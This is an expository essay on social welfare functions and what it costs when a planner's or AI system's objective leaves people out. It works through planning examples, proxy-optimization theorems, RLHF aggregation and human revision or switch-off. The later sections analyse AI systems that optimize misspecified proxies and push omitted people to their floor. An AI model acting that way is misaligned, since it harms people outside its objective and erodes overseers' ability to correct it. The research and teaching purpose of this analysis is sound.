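# Leaving people out of an objective: what exclusion costs under utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin welfare

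## Social welfare functions and the people an objective leaves out

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how well everyone's life goes in them. Welfare economists and moral philosophers use such rules to compare policies that help some people and hurt others, and to argue about how much extra weight, if any, the badly off should get. The rules can also measure the damage when a planner, an institution or an AI system pursues a goal that leaves out some of the people it affects.

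Suppose a city has ten districts of equal population. The planning office has records for only nine, because the census missed the tenth, an informal settlement. The office scores each draft plan by the average well-being of the people in those nine districts and adopts the plan with the highest score. Everyone starts at a well-being level of 50. The winning plan raises the nine districts to 60, partly by sending the freight traffic and the waste incinerator to the tenth, whose residents drop to 5. The office's score rises from 50 to 60. Whether the city is better or worse off depends on how one combines the ten districts' levels, and the standard rules do not all rank the plan the same way.

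An objective is the quantity that a planner, institution or AI system sets out to increase, here the average over nine districts. The residents of the tenth are an omitted group because the plan changes their lives but the objective does not include their well-being. In milder cases, the objective includes a group's well-being but gives it too little weight. A well-being level is a number for how well a person's life goes, on a scale that allows comparison between people. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit requires each extra unit to stand for a roughly equal benefit, so that a rise from 99 to 100 benefits one person as much as a rise from 9 to 10 benefits another. The units therefore cannot be dollars, since a dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Parfit also warns that these numbers look more precise than the facts about people's lives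 can be.

Each outcome can now be written as a list of these numbers. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022), define a social welfare function as a rule for ranking such lists, and so for ranking the outcomes they represent. The city's list was (50, 50, …, 50) before the plan and is (60, 60, …, 60, 5) after it.

### Five rules

Write w₁, w₂, …, w_N for the levels of N people, and W for the score of an outcome.

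- The utilitarian sum, W = w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N, ranks outcomes by total well-being, whoever has it.
- A prioritarian function, W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(w_N), passes each level through a strictly increasing and strictly concave function g before adding, so that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is.
- The Nash product, W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_N, multiplies the levels, all of which must lie above zero, so that doubling one person's level exactly makes up for halving another's.
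- Maximin, W = min(w₁, w₂, …, w_N), ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person alone.
- Leximin sorts each list from lowest to highest and puts x above y if x₍ₖ₎ > y₍ₖ₎ at the first position k where the sorted lists differ, which amounts to maximin with ties broken by the second worst off, then the third, and so on.

"Strictly increasing" means that more well-being always adds to the score. "Strictly concave" means that g keeps flattening as levels rise. With the square root, for example, three extra units raise √w from 1 to 2 for someone at level 1, but only from 9 to about 9.17 for someone at level 81. Any other function with the same general shape would also do, so prioritarianism is a family of rules. Economists often index the family by a number for inequality aversion, γ. The rule is the plain sum when γ is 0 and approaches maximin as γ grows.

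The Nash product belongs to this family. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the logarithm is increasing and concave, so multiplying levels ranks outcomes the same way as adding up log(w). The rankings given by the logarithm and the square root depend on the zero point, the level of life that gets the number zero. Adding 100 to everybody's level can change these rankings, but not those given by the utilitarian sum or maximin.

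Adler and Norheim treat leximin as the rough counterpart of the maximin idea in John Rawls's theory of justice. Unlike the other four rules, leximin produces a ranking that no numerical score can reproduce.

### Three axioms that separate the rules

Economists compare these rules by axioms, which are conditions on how a ranking must treat lists of well-being levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) starts from three background conditions, which it describes as controversial when taken together. Under Pareto Indifference, two outcomes are equally good if each person is as well off in one as in the other. Under Strong Pareto, an outcome is better if at least one person is better off and nobody is worse off. Under Anonymity, shuffling the same levels among different people makes no moral difference.

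The planning office's objective violates the last two. If the tenth district rises from 5 back to 50 while the others stay at 60, the office's score does not change, contrary to Strong Pareto. If instead the first and tenth districts trade places, so that the first is at 5 and the tenth at 60, the score falls from 60 to about 53.9. The pattern of welfare is the same, but the worst-off district is now one with records. Maximin also violates Strong Pareto, but for a different reason: it ranks (5, 60) and (5, 90) as equally good.

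The differences among the five rules come out in three further axioms.

Under the Pigou-Dalton axiom, transferring well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off person improves the outcome, provided that nothing is lost, the gap between them shrinks and no one else is affected. In the encyclopedia's example, (10, 2, 25, 5) becomes (7, 5, 25, 5) when the first person gives three units to the second. The total is 42 both times, so the utilitarian sum ranks the two lists as equal and fails the axiom. Summing the square roots of well-being ranks the second list higher, because the first two people's contribution rises from about 4.58 to 4.88. Maximin also ranks the second list higher, since the minimum rises from 2 to 5, but it fails the axiom in general. For example, going from (2, 6, 10) to (2, 8, 8) is a Pigou-Dalton transfer that leaves the minimum at 2.

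Separability requires that people whose levels are the same in both outcomes have no influence on the ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, the first two of four people can have either 5 each or 10 and 3, while the other two have 5 each in both cases. If 5 each is the better option for the first two, it must still be better when the other two have 80 and 30. Any rule that adds up one term per person satisfies this, since the terms for people whose levels don't change cancel. Maximin violates separability because it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (10, 3, 5, 5) but ranks (5, 5, 1, 1) and (10, 3, 1, 1) as equal.

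Leximin violates continuity, which requires that a strict ranking survive small enough changes. It ranks (1, 9, 12, 15) above (1, 7, 50, 100) because the worst off are level and the second worst off has 9 instead of 7. If everyone in the first list loses a thousandth of a unit, the ranking reverses. Any smaller loss would also reverse it, because the worst-off person would have less than 1, and under leximin no advantage to the others can make up for that.

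| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian functions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash product (levels above zero) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |

The entries for the sum, the prioritarian functions and leximin agree with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The entries for maximin follow from the lists above, and those for the Nash product follow from its equivalence to a sum of logarithms. The encyclopedia also reports that any ranking that meets the background conditions and all three axioms must be prioritarian.

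If two plans leave the tenth district at the same level, a planner using a separable rule can omit it and still rank the plans correctly. Under other rules, omitting people whom the choice does not affect can produce the wrong ranking. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a generalized-Gini rule, which multiplies the lowest level by the largest weight, the next lowest by a smaller one, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the effect of moving Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90 depends on the level of a third person, Rick, whom the change does not affect. If Rick is at 70, the score rises from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it falls from 230 to 228.

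### Where the priority view came from

Parfit's *Equality or Priority?*, first given as a lecture at the University of Kansas in November 1991, starts from a case by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the first would flourish. Parfit puts the children's welfare at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb, so the suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the worse-off child and called moving to the city an egalitarian decision.

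Parfit distinguished two reasons for choosing the city. One is that inequality is bad in itself. The other, which he named the Priority View, is that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. He compared it to altitude: people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, how much a benefit matters depends on the recipient's absolute level, not on how they compare with others. The view also escapes what he called the Levelling Down Objection, which is that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must hold that blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even with no benefit to the blind.

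Parfit did not say how much priority the worse off should have, but in his own example the ranking depends on the amount. The suburb still ranks first under the square root, by 8 to about 7.63, and under the Nash product, by 225 to 200. The city ranks first only under a more sharply curved function, such as g(w) = −1/w, and then narrowly.

Economists had been using the formula for two decades by then, without the name. Adler and Norheim, in the *Introduction* to *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace it to work on social welfare functions from around 1970. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 framework had allowed only each person's ranking of outcomes as an input, which ruled out comparisons between people and therefore even the utilitarian sum. In a 1970 book, Amartya Sen allowed well-being numbers as inputs again. James Mirrlees used a concave function of each person's utility in calculations for his 1971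 study of income taxation. Serge-Christophe Kolm in 1969 and Anthony Atkinson in 1970 used concave functions to measure inequality. Some philosophers had discussed the idea before Parfit (Adler and Norheim cite papers from 1983 and 1984), but sustained debate began with his lecture.

That debate is still open. Some utilitarians object that, under risk, prioritarians must give up either the principle that a policy is better if it gives everyone better prospects or the principle that it is better if its outcome is better however events turn out. The egalitarian Larry Temkin rejects separability because he thinks it is unfair in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Roger Crisp would give no priority to the worse off among people above some threshold, because he thinks it doesn't matter whether we help the rich or the super-rich.

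### One scale for all the rules

A total of 545, a sum of square roots and a product of ten levels cannot be compared directly. They can be compared using the equally distributed equivalent, which Atkinson (1970) introduced in *On the measurement of inequality*. This is the level that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual unequal distribution. Atkinson applied it to incomes, but it works just as well for well-being levels.

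For a prioritarian function, the equivalent level e solves N × g(e) = g(w₁) + … + g(w_N). Solving for e means transforming every level, averaging the results, and then undoing the transformation. If g is the square root, nine of the city's districts contribute 7.746 each after the plan and the tenth contributes 2.236. The average is 7.195, and squaring it gives 51.8. The equivalent level is the ordinary average for the utilitarian sum, the geometric mean for the Nash product, and the minimum for maximin.

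| Rule | Before the plan | After the plan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning office's average (nine districts) | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Utilitarian sum | 50 | 54.5 | +4.5 |
| Prioritarian, g(w) = √w | 50 | 51.8 | +1.8 |
| Nash product | 50 | 46.8 | −3.2 |
| Maximin | 50 | 5 | −45 |

So with the same ten numbers, the plan is an improvement under the sum and under a mildly concave function, but makes things worse under the other two rules. Leximin has no row because it never ranks an unequal list level with an equal one, so it has no equivalent. It ranks the city after the plan above everyone at 5, but below everyone at any level higher than 5.

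The gap between the average and the equivalent measures the welfare lost to inequality under a given rule. Atkinson's index expresses this gap as a share of the average. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank handbook, gives an example using the geometric mean in which the index is 0.162, meaning that welfare is 16.2 percent lower than it would be if the same total income were shared equally. In the city, the loss is about 14 percent under the Nash product and 5 percent under the square root.

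How sharply g curves is a value judgement, and Atkinson wanted it made explicit. When he applied his index to international data, the ranking of countries depended heavily on the degree of inequality aversion. The measure has since been applied beyond income. Yeo (2026), in *Equally-distributed-equivalent from an L-function viewpoint*, notes its growing use in studies of health inequality and examines how the weight on different subgroups shifts as inequality aversion varies.

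### Four ways of being left out

Giving the tenth district zero weight is the plainest way to leave it out, because nothing that happens to its residents can then change the objective. Most writing on prioritarianism leaves out non-human animals in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia also counts only human persons in its population of concern, though it calls the exclusion of animals problematic. On that approach, an outcome in which animals suffer terribly ranks equal to one in which they thrive, as long as no human is affected.

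Giving a group too little weight is harder to spot than leaving it out, because the group still appears in the records. Suppose the city now surveys all ten districts but weights each by the number of forms it returns, and the tenth returns a quarter as many as each of the others. A new plan would raise welfare by 1 in each of the other nine districts and lower it by 20 in the tenth. With equal weights, the total falls by 11. With a weight of one quarter on the tenth, its loss counts as 5, so the weighted total rises by 4 and the plan is approved. Any weight below 0.45 would have the same result. A large enough harm to the tenth district could still stop a plan, which would be impossible under zero weight, but the harm would have to be four times as large as under equal weights.

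A group can also have its full weight and still lose out because the planner measures its well-being wrongly. Gross domestic product, as Adler and Norheim point out, counts the market value of goods and services, so it misses everything people produce or enjoy outside the market. If the city measures well-being by cash income, moving families off the plots where they grow their own food and into low-paid jobs will count as a gain, even if they eat worse than before. None of the five rules can correct this error, because each takes the measure of well-being as an input.

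In the remaining case, the planner asks everyone, records the answers correctly and weights them equally, but loses the group's preferences by averaging. Suppose residents of nine districts want the last bus to leave at 10 p.m., while those of the tenth, many of whom work late shifts, want it at 2 a.m. The average is 10:24 p.m., which is too early for anyone on a late shift. A separate night bus for the tenth district might have suited everybody, but a planner who kept only the average could not know that. The same thing can happen in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's comparisons between answers, if developers pool the comparisons without recording who made them.

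## What strong optimization does to people the objective does not mention

The tenth district fell only as far as 5 because the planning office had few draft plans to choose from. An office that kept searching could find plans that moved the settlement's water main to a neighbouring district, then its clinic, then its bus, and the score would rise a little each time. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out where this kind of search ends for an AI system whose designer cares about many things but has managed to specify only some of them.

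### The model

The model has a human and a robot. The human cares about L attributes of the world, each measured by a number that is better when higher. In the paper's example, the designer of a system that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Four things define a problem of this kind:

- True utility, U(s₁, …, s_L), is continuous and rises strictly with every attribute.
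- A state is feasible only if C(s₁, …, s_L) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing. In effect there is one budget, and more of any attribute uses up some of it.
- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- The robot's objective, which the paper calls a proxy, depends on only J of the L attributes, with J smaller than L.

The robot moves the world step by step through feasible states, and in the long run the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. The route is otherwise unrestricted. In the recommendation example, optimizing for revenue and engagement quality raises true utility at first. It then levels off and falls, because the robot keeps shifting users' limited attention away from the other two attributes. The same happens with every other pair of attributes.

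To study exclusion, let each attribute be one person's well-being level and let U be the social welfare function W. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not apply their model this way themselves. They model the preferences of a single human and leave the aggregation of several people's preferences to future work. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, mentions that different features of the world might be different people's well-being, which presupposes some way of comparing well-being between people. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a post about a related model, suggests that each attribute could be the value function of an individual human. Neither works through particular social welfare functions.

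### Omitted people end at the floor

Theorem 1 in the paper applies to any objective that strictly increases with the attributes it includes. If optimizing such an objective converges to a state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state.

To prove this, suppose the search cannot raise the objective any further and an omitted person is still above the floor. Lowering that person's level slightly would leave the objective unchanged but reduce C, which frees part of the budget. Using that part to raise the level of someone the objective includes would then raise the objective, which contradicts the assumption.

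This argument does not use W, so the result is the same whichever of the five rules is correct. The omitted person loses out because they are using resources that would raise the score elsewhere, even if the planner wishes no one harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the final state may not be bad, since that depends on how much the omitted attributes matter.

Theorem 2 concerns the set of outcomes that the budget allows and that are at least as good as some welfare level u, ignoring the floors. If this set is compact for every u, then for every u, however terrible, and every objective that omits someone, there is a floor low enough that optimization eventually takes welfare down to u or below. If the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails. A compact set here contains its boundary and does not extend to infinity, so moving far enough from any point in the set, in any direction,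 either exceeds the budget or takes welfare below u.

The outcomes within the budget that are at least as good as u form a compact set, so a continuous objective has a highest-scoring outcome among them. If the floor is low enough, the planner can score higher still by taking a little more from an omitted person in that outcome and giving it to an included person. The new outcome is within the budget but scores higher than every outcome in the set, so it must be worse than u. A planner who keeps raising the score will therefore end up with an outcome worse than u.

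### Two people on one budget

Suppose two people share a budget, w₁ + w₂ ≤ 10, so a unit of well-being uses the same amount of the budget whoever gets it. Both start at 5, and the objective is the first person's well-being alone. Theorem 1 implies that the second person ends at the floor b and the first at 10 − b.

Under the utilitarian sum, the feasible outcomes at least as good as u are those with u ≤ w₁ + w₂ ≤ 10. On a graph they form a strip between two parallel lines, unbounded in both directions. The strip is not compact, so the guarantee fails. Each unit the second person loses goes to the first, so the total stays at 10 however low the floor is.

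Now let W = −exp(−w₁) − exp(−w₂), a prioritarian function that, unlike the square root and the logarithm, accepts negative levels. W is always negative, so we can write u as −v, with v positive. If W is at least −v, neither exp(−w₁) nor exp(−w₂) exceeds v, so w₁ and w₂ are both at least −ln v. Given the budget, both are also at most 10 + ln v. The strip is now bounded, so the set is compact and Theorem 2 applies.

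Maximin does not satisfy the theorem's assumption that W rises with everyone's level, because min(w₁, w₂) does not change when only the better-off person gains. The conclusion still holds, because the three steps from compactness to loss do not use that assumption, and the feasible outcomes in which nobody is below u form a compact triangle, with w₁ ≥ u, w₂ ≥ u and w₁ + w₂ ≤ 10. Theorem 1 gives the same answer faster. The second person ends at b and is the worst off, so W = b.

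The table gives the equally distributed equivalent of the final state. It was 5 at the start under all three rules.

| Floor | Final levels | Utilitarian sum | Sum of −exp(−w) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| −10 | 20 and −10 | 5 | −9.31 | −10 |
| −100 | 110 and −100 | 5 | −99.31 | −100 |

With the exponential function, the equivalent level stays about 0.69 above the floor, so for two people this rule is nearly as severe as maximin.

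The utilitarian result depends heavily on the slope of the straight budget line. Suppose a unit for the first person uses twice as much of the budget as a unit for the second, so that 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 15. With a floor of −10, serving only the first person now leaves the two at 12.5 and −10, and total well-being drops from 10 to 2.5. A lower floor would reduce the total further, without limit. Theorem 2's guarantee still fails, but only because it covers every objective that omits someone, and serving only the second person would raise the total. Some exclusions may therefore still be ruinous when the guarantee fails.

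The guarantee can return when each further gain to a person takes more resources than the last. Neth uses the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 with floors at zero, where x and y are happiness and beauty. Here they stand for two people's welfare levels. The first person's level cannot exceed about 4.32 however much the second gives up, so the set is compact even for the plain sum. Starting from 3 each, a planner who serves only the first person lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. With a floor of −10, the total would fall to about −5.7.

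### How low is the floor?

Neth objects that the theorem assumes a low floor and that real floors may be high. If both people in his example start at 2 instead of 3, the same one-sided optimization raises the total from 4 to about 4.25, because the second person hits zero before the trade-offs become bad enough to bring the total below 4. I think the objection is fair, and it is stronger for people than for abstract features, because how badly a person's life can go is partly an empirical matter that the theorem does not address.

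His other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower bound. Transforming an unbounded function so that its values lie between 0 and 1 can preserve its ranking of outcomes, but the transformed function will fail the compactness test. This is awkward for social welfare functions because their purpose is to rank outcomes. Scoring every outcome by its equivalent level, as in the table, removes the ambiguity, because all functions that give the same ranking give the same equivalent level.

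Neth's own replacement is a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, it implies that optimization ends in a state worse than the starting one. The condition needs only a ranking of states, so it can be applied even to leximin. Under maximin and leximin, it holds whenever everyone starts above a common floor. In the two-person case, it also holds for the exponential function but not for the sum, because under the sum 10 and 0 is as good as 5 and 5. Actual Balance does not give the size of the loss, and like both theorems it concerns only the long run, so a planner who stops early may do some good.

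### People are interchangeable

Community well-being and advertising revenue differ in kind, and a designer can reasonably be unsure how to weigh one against the other. Under Anonymity, different people's levels of well-being do not differ in this way, so the loss from omitting someone depends on their level and on the resources their well-being requires, not on who they are.

Interchangeability also settles how much each person should count, which matters because an objective can do great damage without omitting anything. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study objectives that rise with every attribute humans care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant with an objective that rises with both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet its best feasible plan may sacrifice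 satisfaction completely. They prove that if the feasible states are bounded, optimizing some such objective will reduce human value to a given level or below if and only if some efficient state has value that low. (A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling.) They note that the result shows that harmful objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

Equal weights are the obvious correction, but even small departures from them can do harm. Suppose the planner in the two-person case maximizes w₁ + 0.9w₂. Moving a unit from the second person to the first always adds 1 and subtracts 0.9, so the search pushes the second person to the floor, just as it would if their weight were zero. If the planner instead maximizes −exp(−w₁) − 0.9 exp(−w₂), the search stops at about 5.05 and 4.95. Even with a weight of 0.01, the second person would keep about 2.7.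 Wrong weights therefore do less damage under a concave objective than under a linear one, but a person whose weight is exactly zero ends up at the floor under both.

### Shared interests

The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that lowering an omitted person's level always frees something for the others. This is often false between people. If an infectious disease breaks out in the tenth district, the planning office has reason to vaccinate the residents there to protect the other nine districts, even though its objective doesn't include those residents.

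A small example shows how far this protection goes. Two people have ten units of resources between them. If z units go on a flood drain, they each gain 2√z units of well-being, and each remaining unit gives one unit of well-being to whoever receives it. The floor is zero. A planner who cares only about the first person gives the second no private goods but still spends one unit on the drain, because beyond z = 1 another unit spent there would bring the first person less than one unit of well-being. The first person ends with a well-being of 2 + 9 = 11 and the second with 2.

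So the omitted second person does not end at the floor. The planner could lower them to zero only by giving up the drain, which would lower the first person to 10. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the levels 11 and 2 are feasible but 11 and 0 are not, which is impossible if C is strictly increasing. Under a strictly increasing C, lowering one person's level in a feasible state always gives another feasible state, with slack in the constraint.

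The protection is limited, though. A planner who cared about both people would spend four units on drainage and could leave each of them at 7. The second person is therefore five units worse off for being left out, and benefits only from whatever drainage the planner builds for the first person. The second person may lose even that if the planner can save money by cutting them off, for instance because every house needs its own connection to the drain. Public goods protect omitted people best when it is expensive or impossible to exclude them from the benefits.

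People's interests can also conflict directly, as well as through competition for a limited budget. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* gives the example of a person whose gain is their arch-enemy's loss. If the objective includes the enemy but not the person, the planner has a reason to harm that person even when doing so frees no resources.

### Protest and departure

Unlike attributes, people who lose out can also strike, riot, petition, move away or stop using a service, and all of these change the problem the planner faces.

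Protest may change the objective itself. Most Western societies extended the vote during the nineteenth century, and large redistributive programmes followed. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites extended the vote to prevent unrest and revolution. Handing out money would not have been enough, because nothing ensured the payments would continue once the danger had passed, whereas the vote changed who would make later decisions.

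The evidence for this account is good but not conclusive. *Workers of the World, Unite!* tests it on European countries between 1820 and 1938, using revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat. It reports strong support for the account, and some evidence that war led to wider suffrage. A neighbour's revolution is a useful measure because it is largely outside a government's control, but it may spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and the two effects are hard to separate. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that the threat of violence helped in Britain but question whether it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. On their account, as Aidt and Franck summarize it, some of the elite expected a wider electorate to bring a better mix of public spending, so they would have included people whose interests they shared.

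Excluded people have some leverage when they have something the included want or fear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a future in which economic and political systems keep running but no longer depend on human labour or participation. A strike would then do very little harm to the included, so everyone whose work had mattered before would lose an important check on exclusion.

Leaving can protect people or make their exclusion worse. If the tenth district's residents can move to another town and live at a level of 20, nobody who is free to go has to live below 20, which is higher than the city's own floor. But if the objective counts only those who remain, every departure reduces the group's weight. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this for computer systems that learn from their users. The developer repeatedly trains the system to minimize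 average error, and the higher a group's error, the more of its members leave before the next round.

Suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of users and gets wrong answers 40 percent of the time, against 10 percent for the majority, and each group's users leave at a rate equal to its error rate. Ignoring new arrivals, the minority falls to 6.9 percent of users after one round and 4.7 percent after two. These figures leave out refitting the model to the remaining users, which would usually raise the minority's error further because the minority would count for less. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) finds the same self-reinforcing loop when users leave because of errors. In these models, a group that starts with too little weight can move towards having none, even though nobody decided to exclude it.

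### Holding omitted people where they are

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first requires the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the objective is true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, every gain in the objective is an equal gain in true utility, so overoptimization cannot occur.

This means the planner may improve some people's lives only if everyone else stays exactly as well off as before. If two people start at 4 each on a budget of 10, the first can rise to 6 while the second stays at 4. If they start at 5 each, the budget is already used up and nothing can change. Because the omitted people's welfare levels stay fixed, a planner with a separable rule does not need to know them, but one using maximin does.

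The rule protects well-off people as strictly as poor ones. Suppose the omitted person starts at 8 and the included one at 2, with the budget fully used. Moving both to 5 would raise the sum of −exp(−w), but the rule forbids it. Taken literally, the rule also forbids helping an omitted person.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a softer version for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent loses reward if other people end up worse off than in the initial state, but gains nothing if they end up better off. In another version from the paper, the agent's reward depends on whoever would be worst off. Both versions include concern for others as a term in the reward, so a large enough gain to the agent's own goal can still outweigh a harm. Ruling that out would require guaranteeing that no one falls below their starting level.

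The size of the weight matters too. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI agent and a man, Bob, both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path runs through Alice's flower garden. Alice loses 20 points if the flowers are trampled. With no weight on Alice, the agent walks through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it goes round. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, because keeping Bob out as well is now worth 200 points, and Bob has to take the longer path.

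Knowing whom to protect is the harder problem in practice. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes, and Neth adds that people use proxies largely because they can't measure everything. A city with no records for the tenth district can't easily check that the people there are no worse off.

### Revising the objective

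The other remedy is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new objective or switch it off. This alone is not enough. In the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the objective, so the safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only when that frees resources for the included ones.

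The human then has to choose which attributes to include. The paper's criterion is sensitivity, which is how much true utility changes with an attribute divided by how much of the budget the change uses. If the objective contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, any gain in the objective is also a gain in true utility while the world stays close enough to its current state. The human must revise the objective before the robot moves the world beyond that range, so the robot must not change the world faster than people can respond.

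A person's sensitivity is the gain in social welfare per unit of resources spent on them. If raising anyone's level by one unit takes the same resources, sensitivity under a prioritarian function is highest for the worst off. With levels of 2 and 8 and the exponential function, the sensitivities are about 0.135 and 0.0003, so the objective should include only the poorer person. Leaving out the richer one does no harm until their levels meet. Under the utilitarian sum, with the same assumption about resources, everyone's sensitivity is equal, so it can't be used to choose whom to include.

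The two remedies work best together. If U is concave and C is convex, the process converges to the best feasible state as long as the objective always contains the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds the rest fixed. When people have equal costs, each step is a Pigou-Dalton transfer from the best off to the worst off. For example, if three people start at 1, 4 and 10, each step omits one of them, but nobody is omitted for long. The first step brings the people at 1 and 10 to 5.5 each, the next brings the person at 4 and one of those at 5.5 to 4.75 each, and all three levels approach 5.

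Neth objects that the procedure requires measuring every feature's sensitivity, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a weaker policy of optimizing until things start getting worse overall, then trying to build a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but even that may be hard to tell when the people being harmed are missing from the records. Unlike attributes, people can report their own losses if someone will listen.

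Someone also has to want to revise the objective. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model wants true utility to rise, and the only obstacle is that it is hard to specify. A planning office that answers only to the nine districts has no such motive, and may keep omitting the tenth even after the census finds it.

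## When exclusion costs a utilitarian sum only the group's share

People whom an objective omits tend to end at the floor. If the floor is zero, the utilitarian sum can lose no more than the well-being those people would otherwise have had. Leaving out a group that holds a tenth of all welfare then costs at most a tenth of the total. This share bound rests on four premises:

- Nobody's well-being can fall below zero.
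- "Share" means the group's share of total welfare, not its share of the population.
- The people whom the objective includes do not lose as a result of the exclusion.
- The sum adds up well-being, not money or other resources.

Suppose a planner who counted everyone would choose a plan that gives the included people a total of A and the omitted group a total of B. A planner who omits the group maximizes the included people's total, so they still have at least A, and the omitted group has at least zero. The new total is therefore at least A, and the loss is at most B. As a fraction of the original total, that is B/(A + B), the group's share.

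A planner who maximizes the included people's total well-being will usually satisfy the premise that they do not lose. The plan that is best for everyone is also available to this planner, who will pick another only if it gives the included people at least A.

A group's share of total welfare can be very different from its share of the population. After the city's plan, the tenth district has a tenth of the people but only 5 of the 545 units of well-being, so reducing it to zero would lower the sum by less than 1 percent even if nobody else gained anything. The worse off a group already is, the less the sum can fall if that group loses everything. Excluding a well-off group can lower the sum much more. If nine people have 5 units each and one has 55, omitting that one person could lower the sum by 55 percent.

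### Four people on one budget

Suppose the squares of four people's levels must sum to no more than 100, and no level can fall below zero. Serving all four equally puts each at 5. A planner who serves fewer people divides the whole budget equally among them and leaves the rest at zero.

| People served | Level of each | Total | Loss | Excluded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 20 | none | none |
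| 3 | 5.77 | 17.3 | 13% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.07 | 14.1 | 29% | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 75% |

The losses are smaller than the shares because the included people benefit from what the planner takes from the excluded. Leaving out one person frees 25 units of the budget. Spreading those units over the other three raises their combined well-being by about 2.3, while the omitted person loses 5.

With a linear budget, where the levels themselves can sum to at most 20, exclusion does not reduce the total, just as in the two-person case. The total is 20 whether the planner serves four people or one.

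Both budgets follow a general rule. If the constraint limits the sum of the levels, each raised to a power k, and the planner serves a fraction p of the people, the utilitarian sum falls by a fraction 1 − p^(1 − 1/k). This loss is zero when k is 1. It approaches the excluded share, 1 − p, as k grows, because the included people can hardly use the freed resources. With k at 10, serving two of the four people would lower the sum by 46 percent, close to the excluded share of 50 percent.

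### Well-being below zero

The loss can exceed the group's share if welfare can fall below zero. Suppose everyone starts at 1, and pursuing an objective that omits a tenth of the people lowers their welfare to −20 while everyone else stays at 1. The average falls from 1 to 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. This drop is more than twice the original average, though the group held only 10 percent of the total welfare. A fall to −9 would have been enough to cancel the welfare of the other nine-tenths.

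Unlike the utilitarian ranking, the share bound needs a meaningful zero, because adding 100 to everybody's level would change every share. A natural choice is to set zero at a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. A life of untreated agony may well then fall below zero.

The bound can be stated without a zero point by adding up how far each omitted person's well-being can fall before reaching the floor. With a floor of zero, this sum is the group's total well-being, as before. With a floor of −20, it is 21 units for each omitted person, so the bound still holds but is much weaker. The height of the floor matters here, as it did for the compactness theorem.

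Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example from RLHF in which average utility can fall without limit. The goal is to maximise the average utility of users. One answer is worth 1 unit more than an alternative to 70 percent of users and M units less to the other 30 percent. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons scores that answer higher however large M is, because someone who stands to lose 100 units picks the alternative hardly more often than someone who stands to lose 10. Choosing that answer instead of the alternative leaves users worse off by an average of 2.3 units when M is 10 and 29.3 units when M is 100.

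### When the included people lose as well

The included people may depend on those whom the objective omits. Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 1, and the objective omits the person who maintains the pumps that supply everyone's water. If that person's welfare falls to zero and the other nine fall to 0.8 each as the pumps fail, total welfare drops from 10 to 7.2. This is a 28 percent loss, although the omitted person's share of the total was 10 percent.

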